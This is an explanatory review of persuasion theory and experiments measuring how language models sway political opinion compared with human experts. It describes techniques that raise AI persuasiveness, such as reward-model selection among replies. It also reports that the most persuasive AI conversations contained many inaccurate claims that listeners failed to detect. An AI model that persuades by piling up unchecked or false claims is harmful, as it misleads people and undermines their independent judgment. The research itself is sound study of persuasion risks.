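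A persuader can do worse than in the prosecutor example if listeners are suspicious enough. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that silence means 9 or less, so a salesman with a 9 will prove that too, and so on down the scale. Buyers therefore assume the worst about anything he withholds, and he does best to disclose everything. If the judge knew that the prosecutor already held conclusive proof one way or the other, she would likewise treat his silence as proof of innocence, and he would get 30 convictions instead of 60.

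This works only if buyers can tell that the salesman is withholding something. Limited attention also helps him. In a second version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a few of the available facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Rational buyers still assume that the unreported facts are no more favorable than the least favorable one he reported, but they no longer learn everything.

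Real people are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyers. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act and withheld information accordingly, so exploiting this weakness evidently doesn't require superhuman ability.

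### Changing the starting point

A persuader could also try to raise the listener's prior without giving her any evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this kind of framing to the Bayesian model. In their main example, a clothing brand chooses a slogan that affects how shoppers see all its products, and then uses discounts to signal which products are good.

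Framing would help the prosecutor a lot. If his opening words raised the judge's prior from 30% to 40%, he could design an investigation that pointed to guilt for two-thirds of innocent defendants, and she would still be 50% sure of guilt when she saw that result. He would get about 77 convictions in 100 cases, and only about 53 of the 100 verdicts would be right.

Finding the best frame may be difficult. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the evidence is fixed, choosing the best starting belief is computationally hard in general, and a small error in predicting a frame's effect can change the outcome sharply. These problems are less severe when the frame and the evidence are chosen together. They also used language models to search for slogans and predict how shoppers would see them, so those results depend on how closely the predictions match real shoppers' views.

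Some listeners' beliefs might change even when a message contains no evidence. Many people give too little weight to what they already know about how common something is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) studies a judge who makes this mistake every time she updates. After an empty message, her new odds are her old odds raised to a power below one, which moves her belief toward 50%. If the power is one-half, a judge who starts at 1% will be at 9% after one empty message, 24% after two and 36% after three.

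Empty messages alone would never take the listener past 50%, but they would greatly reduce the evidence needed to reach 99%. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) also finds that spreading information over several steps can help a persuader against biased listeners, but never against a Bayesian one. These results concern mathematical rules, and experiments would be needed to find out whether real people drift like this when they hear nothing new.

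### Explaining facts the listener already has

A lawyer giving a closing argument tells the jury what the evidence they have already heard means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who can only interpret existing evidence in this way. In the model, a listener accepts a new interpretation if it makes the known facts more probable than her own interpretation does, and then uses it to update her beliefs.

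Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that all five had the same chance of success, and before seeing the record she considered every possible value of that chance equally likely. She now gives the sixth company a 57% chance of success. A persuader tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which would put the chance at 80%. She accepts his account because the exact record was more probable under it (8.3%) than under hers (1.7%), even though hers is true in this example. If she were willing to consider any interpretation, he could raise her estimate to 99%.

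There is a limit here too:

highest belief = prior ÷ probability of the facts under the listener's own interpretation (at most 1)

A story can at most imply that the observed facts were certain to occur if the claim is true, and it has to explain those facts at least as well as the listener's own account does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor named Pat, who thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest in a fund if he is at least 50% sure it is good. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year, so 35% of all funds did. When he sees a fund with high returns, his belief that it is good rises to 43%. A broker can raise it to 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, with a story in which all the good funds were among that 35%, and Pat invests. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would have been 33%, and no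 story about last year's returns would have persuaded him to invest.

This resembles the earlier formula, but it gives much less protection. The broker chooses his story after seeing the returns, so he can raise Pat's belief whatever they are. If the returns had been low, a different story could have raised it to 20 ÷ 65, or 31%. Pat's average belief would then be 0.35 × 57% + 0.65 × 31%, or 40%, which is twice his prior. A Bayesian who allowed for the broker's freedom to choose the story would still average 20%.

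More information can make this worse. Any particular sequence of ten coin flips has a probability of less than 0.1%, and a long record of someone's career is far less probable. Moving the official from 1% to 99% would require facts that she considered about 1% likely or less, and almost any detailed file would be that improbable. But facts with only one reasonable interpretation limit the persuader, and enough of them would defeat him.

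Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the idea to *Good to Great*, Jim Collins's 2001 business book about 11 companies whose shares had far outperformed the market for 15 years. They calculate that the data available at the time were eight times as likely if the companies had really changed as if they had not. In the nearly 20 years after publication, the same companies did slightly worse than average. The book was still a top-five business bestseller in 2016–2017.

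The listener in this model is naive because she doesn't ask how many stories the persuader considered before choosing one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find broadly similar results if she demands a better fit from persuaders she knows to be biased. A rival persuader helps more, but doesn't necessarily lead her to the truth. When a prosecutor and a defense lawyer both offer stories about ambiguous evidence, the jury in the model reaches the verdict it would have reached without that evidence. This is because the most convincing story makes the evidence unsurprising, and unsurprising evidence gives the jury no reason to change its mind.

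### Changing what the listener wants

All these limits take the listener's goals as fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow define persuasion as changing beliefs and assume that the persuader can't affect how much the listener values each outcome. Many real appeals try to change how much the listener values an outcome by arousing pity, loyalty, ambition or shame.

An appeal of this kind changes the threshold. Suppose an applicant's sad story makes the official feel that wrongly refusing him would be as bad as wrongly approving him. Her threshold falls from 99% to 50%, which raises the limit only from 1% to 2%. But if she comes to feel that a wrongful refusal would be 99 times worse, her threshold falls to 1% and she will approve every request, even though she still thinks 99% of them are illegitimate. Probability theory doesn't limit how far someone's values can move, so any such limit would have to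 come from psychology.

### Moving opinion in either direction

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes how chatbots have shifted the opinions of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Suppose a chatbot raises average agreement with a policy by ten points when told to argue for it, and lowers agreement by ten points when told to argue against it. These shifts might seem to break the rule that a rational listener's expected belief can't change.

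The two groups weren't necessarily irrational to move toward the sides the chatbot argued. Each group heard real arguments for one side, and a Bayesian might have moved the same way if she thought the chatbot was simply telling her what it knew. If people didn't know which side they would hear, and each was equally likely, their expected change in belief was zero, as it should be for a Bayesian.

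The shifts are harder to reconcile with the rule if people knew that a coin flip had decided the chatbot's side. The flip is not evidence about the policy, so they should have expected a good case for either side. They should move toward the assigned side if the case is stronger than they expected and away from it if the case is weaker. If their expectations are accurate, these shifts should cancel out over many issues. A consistent shift toward the assigned side would suggest that people underestimate how good a case a skilled persuader can make for almost anything, as the judge did when she didn't know about the other 19 tests.

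Even that might be a mistake people could learn to correct, since few have had much practice arguing with a machine that can produce so many facts so quickly. Agreement with a policy reflects values as well as beliefs about facts, and the rule doesn't apply to values. A better test would ask people for the probability of something checkable, tell them that the side being argued was chosen at random, and repeat this over many questions.

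Rationality therefore sets a strict ceiling only if the listener has an accurate prior, a fixed threshold, and a correct understanding of how the persuader selects evidence and explanations. An official who follows written rules and checks documents independently might come close to meeting these conditions. Someone chatting with a persuasive stranger probably won't, and the limit on how far she can be moved depends on how much she discounts what she hears.

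## How persuasion grows with model size, training and conversation

Experiments can measure how much listeners change their views, and whether better persuaders continue to produce larger changes. Language models are easier to study this way than human advocates, because researchers can give the same task to models that differ mainly in size or training. They usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models are better at most things, so if persuasion has a low ceiling, the gains in persuasion from added size should shrink toward zero.

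### Twenty-four models and one short message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models, ranging from 70 million parameters to probably at least 300 billion. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans read one of these 720 messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

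A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models did better, roughly according to this rule:

effect in pp = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

The natural logarithm (ln) of the number of parameters rises by about 0.69 with each doubling, so each doubling adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 pp. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.9 pp. Going from one billion parameters to two billion adds as much as going from one trillion to two trillion. Adding another 10 pp would take a model about 2,800 times as large.

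A logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the rule implies no ceiling. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, predicted an "imminent ceiling" for single messages. They scored each message out of 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no detectable effect on readers, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference, so larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they scored higher. The largest models already scored a perfect 3 and had nothing more to gain in this way.

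But a perfect score here is only a scale ceiling, since a dull school essay and a great speech would both get 3 out of 3. The result suggests that the weakest models failed because they lacked basic competence, but it is little help in comparing models that are all competent. The researchers also warn that the score might simply correlate with some other quality they didn't measure.

In the published version, Hackenburg and colleagues added a second reason to expect a ceiling. Of the several curves they fitted to the data, a log-logistic curve, which levels off, fit best. If that curve is right, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and 30 trillion parameters would add only 1.25 pp. Under a power law, which keeps rising, the gain would be perhaps 5 pp.

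These curves fit the data almost equally well. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithm and 1.51 for the power law. The top end of each curve also depends heavily on two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret and whose developers trained them in their own ways. If that training made them less persuasive, the flattening may have little to do with size. The researchers think this is unlikely because both models readily wrote political messages when asked.

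The estimated ceiling is about 12 percentage points for short messages from models not trained to persuade. It probably varies by topic. Opinions on affirmative action moved little, and larger models hardly increased the effect, while opinions on veterans' health care moved much more, and the effect kept growing with model size.

The effects of individual messages also varied, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points after allowing for the issue and the model. That is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. If the effects follow a bell curve, someone who could always pick the best of 12 messages would gain about 5.6 percentage points without a larger model.

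### What conversation and training added

In a summary of the study, Bocconi University suggests that governments may need to worry less about model size than about targeting, repetition and dialogue. The same research group, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested dialogue next. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), they had UK adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, but only about 42,000 different people, because many took part more than once. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

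The table shows what each change added to the average effect, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the computation in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training for GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
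| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a written message. The paper reports a 41% advantage for GPT-4o, but its own figures work out at 48%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study was smaller. A conversation contains more words than a 200-word message and takes longer, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from answering people's objections. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

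Larger models were still more persuasive. Size here means the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicted the results about as well as a flexible curve, so there was no clear sign that the gains were leveling off.

Post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. The researchers expected a hundredfold increase in computation to add only 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both thought to be considerably larger. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more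 persuasive.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present new facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about the listener's views and listens before arguing. Instructions that produced more fact-checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 percentage points per claim. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, because the instructions also changed the tone and structure of the conversation.

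### Picking the best of 12 replies

The researchers tried two ways of training open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to be more persuasive. The first was to have them imitate about 9,000 unusually successful conversations. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance. One reason may be that some of the conversations succeeded because of who was listening, so imitating the AI's side of them would teach a model nothing useful.

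The second method used a reward model to choose what to say:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations for which they knew each person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuaded the person would be at the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent it from fitting the quirks of its training examples.
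4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the last experiment.
5. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The process started again when the participant answered.

The paper counts this as post-training, although the persuading model itself did not change. It generated the same kinds of replies as before, and the system discarded all but one.

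This kind of selection can only help if the replies differ. When their effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is roughly

gain = judge's accuracy × SD of the replies' effects × expected lead of the best reply

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects. On average, the best of 12 replies is 1.63 SD better than a typical one, the best of 20 is 1.87 SD better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 SD better. If the replies' effects have an SD of 1 pp and the judge's accuracy is 0.5, choosing among 12 replies gains 0.8 pp, and choosing among 1,000 gains only 1.6 pp. Halving the SD would halve both gains.

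Selection helped open models more than commercial ones. The researchers suggest this may be because extensive training by developers makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Both sets of results may underestimate the method, since the candidates at each turn all came from a model following the same instructions, and a wider mix would have given the reward model more choice. A developer could also train the persuading model directly on the scores, which might produce replies it wouldn't otherwise write, but the researchers didn't test this.

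In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that selecting among candidate replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 pp to about 9 pp. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models" can match huge commercial ones. This is true of the model that wrote the replies, but the judge that chose among them was a version of GPT-4o. Someone with only a laptop would need a much smaller judge, and the experiments don't show how well that would work.

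### All the methods together

Someone trying to win an election would use every method that worked. Adding up the gains in the table would be misleading, because several of the methods seem to work partly by getting the model to make more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues instead searched the conversations they had already collected for the most persuasive combinations of methods.

The researchers first used a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict how much people's opinions would shift under each combination of model, instructions, training and personalization. They predicted each conversation's result using only data from the others. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those people's opinions had shifted. Some combinations look good by luck, which would have inflated the estimate if the researchers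 had chosen the best combinations and measured them with the same data.

The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 pp (26.5 in the preprint), compared with 15.2 pp. People who disagree have more room to move on the scale, which probably explains part of why the effect was larger among them.

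An effect of 15.9 pp is well above the 12-pp ceiling from the earlier study, so that ceiling must have depended on the medium, the training or the particular issues, and wasn't a general limit on how far people can be persuaded. The new figure is the average for the best combinations that one group of researchers tested, using models from 2025 or earlier and conversations of no more than ten turns, so it isn't a ceiling either.

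### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive conversations also contained more errors. The researchers used GPT-4o to find 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims met that threshold.

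In the 500 most promising conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. Across all conversations, it made an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of which were inaccurate. Participants therefore read almost seven inaccurate claims on average in the first group, compared with about one overall.

The same trade-off appeared within single models. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Across all instructions, its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the less persuasive August 2024 version's. Selection by the reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy, but by only 2.2 points.

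The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the conditions in each experiment gives better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were less persuasive.

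The errors may occur because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately. If so, a model with better knowledge or a good search tool might be just as persuasive without the errors. Most participants had only one short conversation before answering, so the experiments can't show what happens when listeners discover the errors. Over a longer relationship, an AI that was often wrong might lose people's trust.

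### Campaign advertisements and newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the question with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average.

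The chatbots also did better than an advertisement when they argued against a $15 minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 points compared with an estimated 5.9. This comparison is less secure because a technical fault left the advertisement's video blank, so the researchers took its effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. All these figures are changes in the share of supporters, not average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

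The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video advertisement. The comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between chatbots and advertisements, if voters are willing to talk to a chatbot. But it doesn't show that the chatbots were better than the advertisers at choosing what to say in a minute.

In November 2025, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, this time without advertisements. The effects were 18.7, 15.6, 14.7 and 11.8 points respectively. The chatbots now always argued against the participant's view, unlike in August, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether the newer models were more persuasive. The developer does seem to matter, because Claude had the largest average effect and Grok the smallest in both experiments.

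Chen and colleagues also gave some chatbots the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the levers study. Overall, these did no better than a plain request to persuade. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with the plain request to 11.0 with the fact-heavy instructions, and GPT-4.1's had fallen by less in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but both gains were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

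There is a possible explanation in the transcripts. With the plain request, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest a concrete step, such as calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such suggestions, but not in conversations with more sources and numbers. The suggestions may not have caused the changes, since a chatbot might be more inclined to propose a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded. Still, facts are evidently not the only effective approach. Even if people can absorb only a limited number of facts in ten minutes, other ways of persuading them may not have that limit.

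### Whether developers can train persuasion cheaply enough

Some skeptics doubt that AI will ever get enough practice to become much more persuasive, because feedback from human listeners is so slow. Language models can learn from text what people believe and want, but predicting people isn't the same as knowing what to say to change their minds.

The reward model is evidence against the strong form of this argument. Its 56,283 training conversations, at nine minutes each, come to about 8,400 hours. At £8 an hour, roughly the rate in the single-message study, the listeners' time would cost about £68,000. The surveys before and after the conversations would add to that, but a large AI company could easily afford a hundred times as much.

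The results were modest, though, especially for commercial models, and part of the difficulty is noise. If one reply is truly 1 percentage point more persuasive than another, and people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 3,200 conversations with each. A reward model reduces this problem by learning from features that many replies share. It would probably learn much less about rare or subtle techniques, which may be what a persuader needs to go far beyond the best humans.

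Developers also have data from everyday conversations in which people argue with chatbots and sometimes write that they have changed their minds. These remarks are easy to collect, but some are merely polite, and many people who change their minds never say so. The gain between the two versions of GPT-4o could also have been a side effect of other training, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI keeps the details secret.

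An accurate simulated audience would be the cheapest source of feedback. The reward model was already similar to one, since it learned to predict what people would write next, and the replies it chose persuaded real people. But it only had to rank a dozen or so ordinary replies. A persuader that practiced against it millions of times would probably learn to exploit its mistakes, as it would with any simulated listener. A developer could limit this by regularly testing the persuader on real people and retraining the simulation on the results, which would take far fewer human conversations than training on people alone.

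## AI against expert human persuaders

A low skill ceiling would leave only small gaps between ordinary persuaders, the best humans and AI. To measure those gaps, researchers need to give the same task to AI and to skilled humans who have good reasons to win.

### Earlier contests

The first comparisons with experts used written messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) collected messages on divisive US issues from professional political consultants and had GPT-4 write its own. In an experiment with 4,955 people, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the consultants, and more persuasive on some issues.

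*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on live debates between people and either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without that information, its lead was small enough to be due to chance, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard.

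*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while persuaders tried to steer them toward an assigned answer that was randomly either right or wrong. Quiz takers who ignored the persuader would have chosen the assigned answer about half the time. They chose it 59.9% of the time with a human persuader and 67.5% of the time with Claude. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when the assigned answer was wrong, but only 3.5 when it was right. Claude's influence also declined over the ten questions, while the humans' influence did not. The researchers attribute this to quiz takers finding out that Claude was unreliable.

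### Laypeople, canvassers and debaters

These paid persuaders were still ordinary members of the public. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders for the study of elite debaters mentioned earlier, first released as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were told to rely on facts and evidence.

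| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
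| AI | 6 models | Instructions only | about 13.9 |

The AI figure is the average of the first two experiments. An analysis that pools the first three puts it nearer 12.9.

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions every group would argue. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

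The AI beat every group. Its lead was statistically significant on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 pp.

### How much skill mattered among the humans

Coached debaters had about twice the effect of random laypeople, so skill matters. Within each group, though, people differed little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the true effects of persuaders in the same group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If that is right, a persuader who is better than 99% of the group moves listeners only about 1.6 points more than its average member does. Among the elite debaters, the observed differences were no larger than chance would produce.

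None of the 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI average either. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below the AI.

The method makes this result look a little stronger than it is. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 18 of them could easily be off by 5 points in either direction. The researchers therefore used a standard technique that pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which also makes any exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. But if every human had been as persuasive as the AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by luck. A few exceptional persuaders could have gone undetected, but there can't have been many.

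Coaching did not reveal much untapped skill either. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, see its instructions, look up how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their estimated gain in persuasion was 1.0 pp in the researchers' direct comparison, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Even a gain at the top of that range would have closed less than half of the original 6-pp gap. However, eight hours is a short time to learn from an AI, given that chess players take years to absorb what computers have taught them.

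Debaters may also not be the best human persuaders. They train to defeat opponents in front of judges, and Chen and colleagues found that opinions moved less in conversations where a chatbot spent more effort rebutting the participant. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. But style alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The human persuaders said they relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the others.

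The results suggest that human persuaders reach a limit of around 10 percentage points in this kind of chat. The same kinds of listeners changed their views more when they talked to an AI, so the limit can't come from the listeners. All the human persuaders must have shared some handicap that neither talent nor coaching removed.

### AI at human speed

Typing speed may have put the elite debaters at a disadvantage. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

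In the second experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace and shortened their replies. A program delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the instructions limited its length. Models are bad at following exact word limits, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average close to the debaters'. The slowed AI averaged 55 words per reply.

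That lowered its result by 4.2 percentage points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference between them was 0.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

So when a frontier model could write no more and no faster than the best human persuaders, it did no better than they did. This is probably the best evidence so far that persuasive skill has a low ceiling in short text messages. The evidence would be stronger if the model had trained for the task, as the debaters did. They had about seven hours of live practice in this format, while the AI was a general-purpose system told to keep its answers short. Nobody has tested a model trained specifically to persuade in 50 words.

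The restriction both reduced the information in the AI's replies and made persuadees wait a minute and a half for each one, so they may have lost interest whatever the replies contained. They rated their enjoyment of these conversations about 6 points lower on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. This suggests that the loss of information mattered more than the waiting.

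### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it makes more fact-checkable claims. It made about 37 in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about equally strong among the humans alone. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasive effect.

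Another explanation, proposed by Liu and colleagues, is that language models sound more certain than people do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this and found that their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. Counting only the accurate ones predicted persuasion less well than counting all of them, with an R² of 0.75. Participants seemed almost unable to detect false claims, since the share of false claims had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners are naturally vigilant, although participants had little time to check anything in a 14-minute chat.

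More claims might persuade more people for several reasons, which the data can't separate. Each claim may make the case slightly more persuasive. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, in which case an AI that could identify that argument in advance would not need the others. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, though they might stop once they learn that a machine can produce a long list for any position.

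The R² of 0.89 comes from only 13 averages, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so it does not prove that making more claims caused more persuasion. The groups that made the most claims also wrote the most words, replied fastest and were all machines. When the researchers compared the number of claims with word count directly, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. That supports the explanation based on claims, but an unmeasured quality, such as the clarity of an argument, could still be responsible.

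The debaters' figures also don't fit the account very well. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims, more than twice as many, but only tied with them. Either a debater's claim is more persuasive than an AI's, or extra claims matter less than the account implies.

Other experiments partly support the claim-density account. *Just the Facts*, a November 2026 paper, reports that an AI that presented relevant facts without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, while one that had to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments reduced it by only 3.8. An AI told to be brief used half as many words as the standard version and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. But the claim-density account predicts a loss of only 1 or 2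 points from a cut of that size, and the experiment's margin of error for a similar comparison was about 4 points. The results show that facts matter, but they don't settle whether the number of facts does. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the account, because instructions to use facts gave no overall gain and made GPT-5 much less persuasive.

### How much room reading speed leaves

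If persuasiveness depends on the number of claims, people's reading speed should limit how much AI can improve. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the studies.

Assume that the whole loss of 4.2 pp came from the cut in claims. Going from 37 claims to 12 means halving the number about 1.6 times, so each doubling would be worth about 2.6 pp:

4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6

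The AI typically wrote six or seven replies of 294 words, or about 1,900 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, reading the AI's replies would take about 8 minutes. Someone who did nothing but read for the full 14 minutes could read about 3,300 words, or 1.7 times as many. That is a little less than one more doubling, and it would add about 2 pp.

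The AI's effect would then be about 16 pp, close to the 15.9 pp that the most persuasive combinations achieved in the earlier study of training and prompting. This may well be a coincidence, since the two studies used different issues and models.

Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, according to Brysbaert. Readers at the slow end of that range could take in only about 30% more text, while those at the fast end could take in slightly more than twice as much. Both would also need time to think and type their replies.

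The effect of doubling the number of claims is even less certain. The elite debaters made about 3 claims and the AI made 37, and the gap in persuasion between them was 6.0 pp, or only 1.7 pp per doubling. At that rate, using the remaining room for more claims would add little more than 1 pp.

An AI could also get around the limit by making more claims per word. At full length it made roughly one claim every 50 words, but the slowed AI made one every 30. At that density, 14 minutes of reading would contain about 110 claims, three times as many as the AI actually made. The same formula would then predict a gain of about 4 pp if people could take in eight claims a minute, though they might well start skimming instead.

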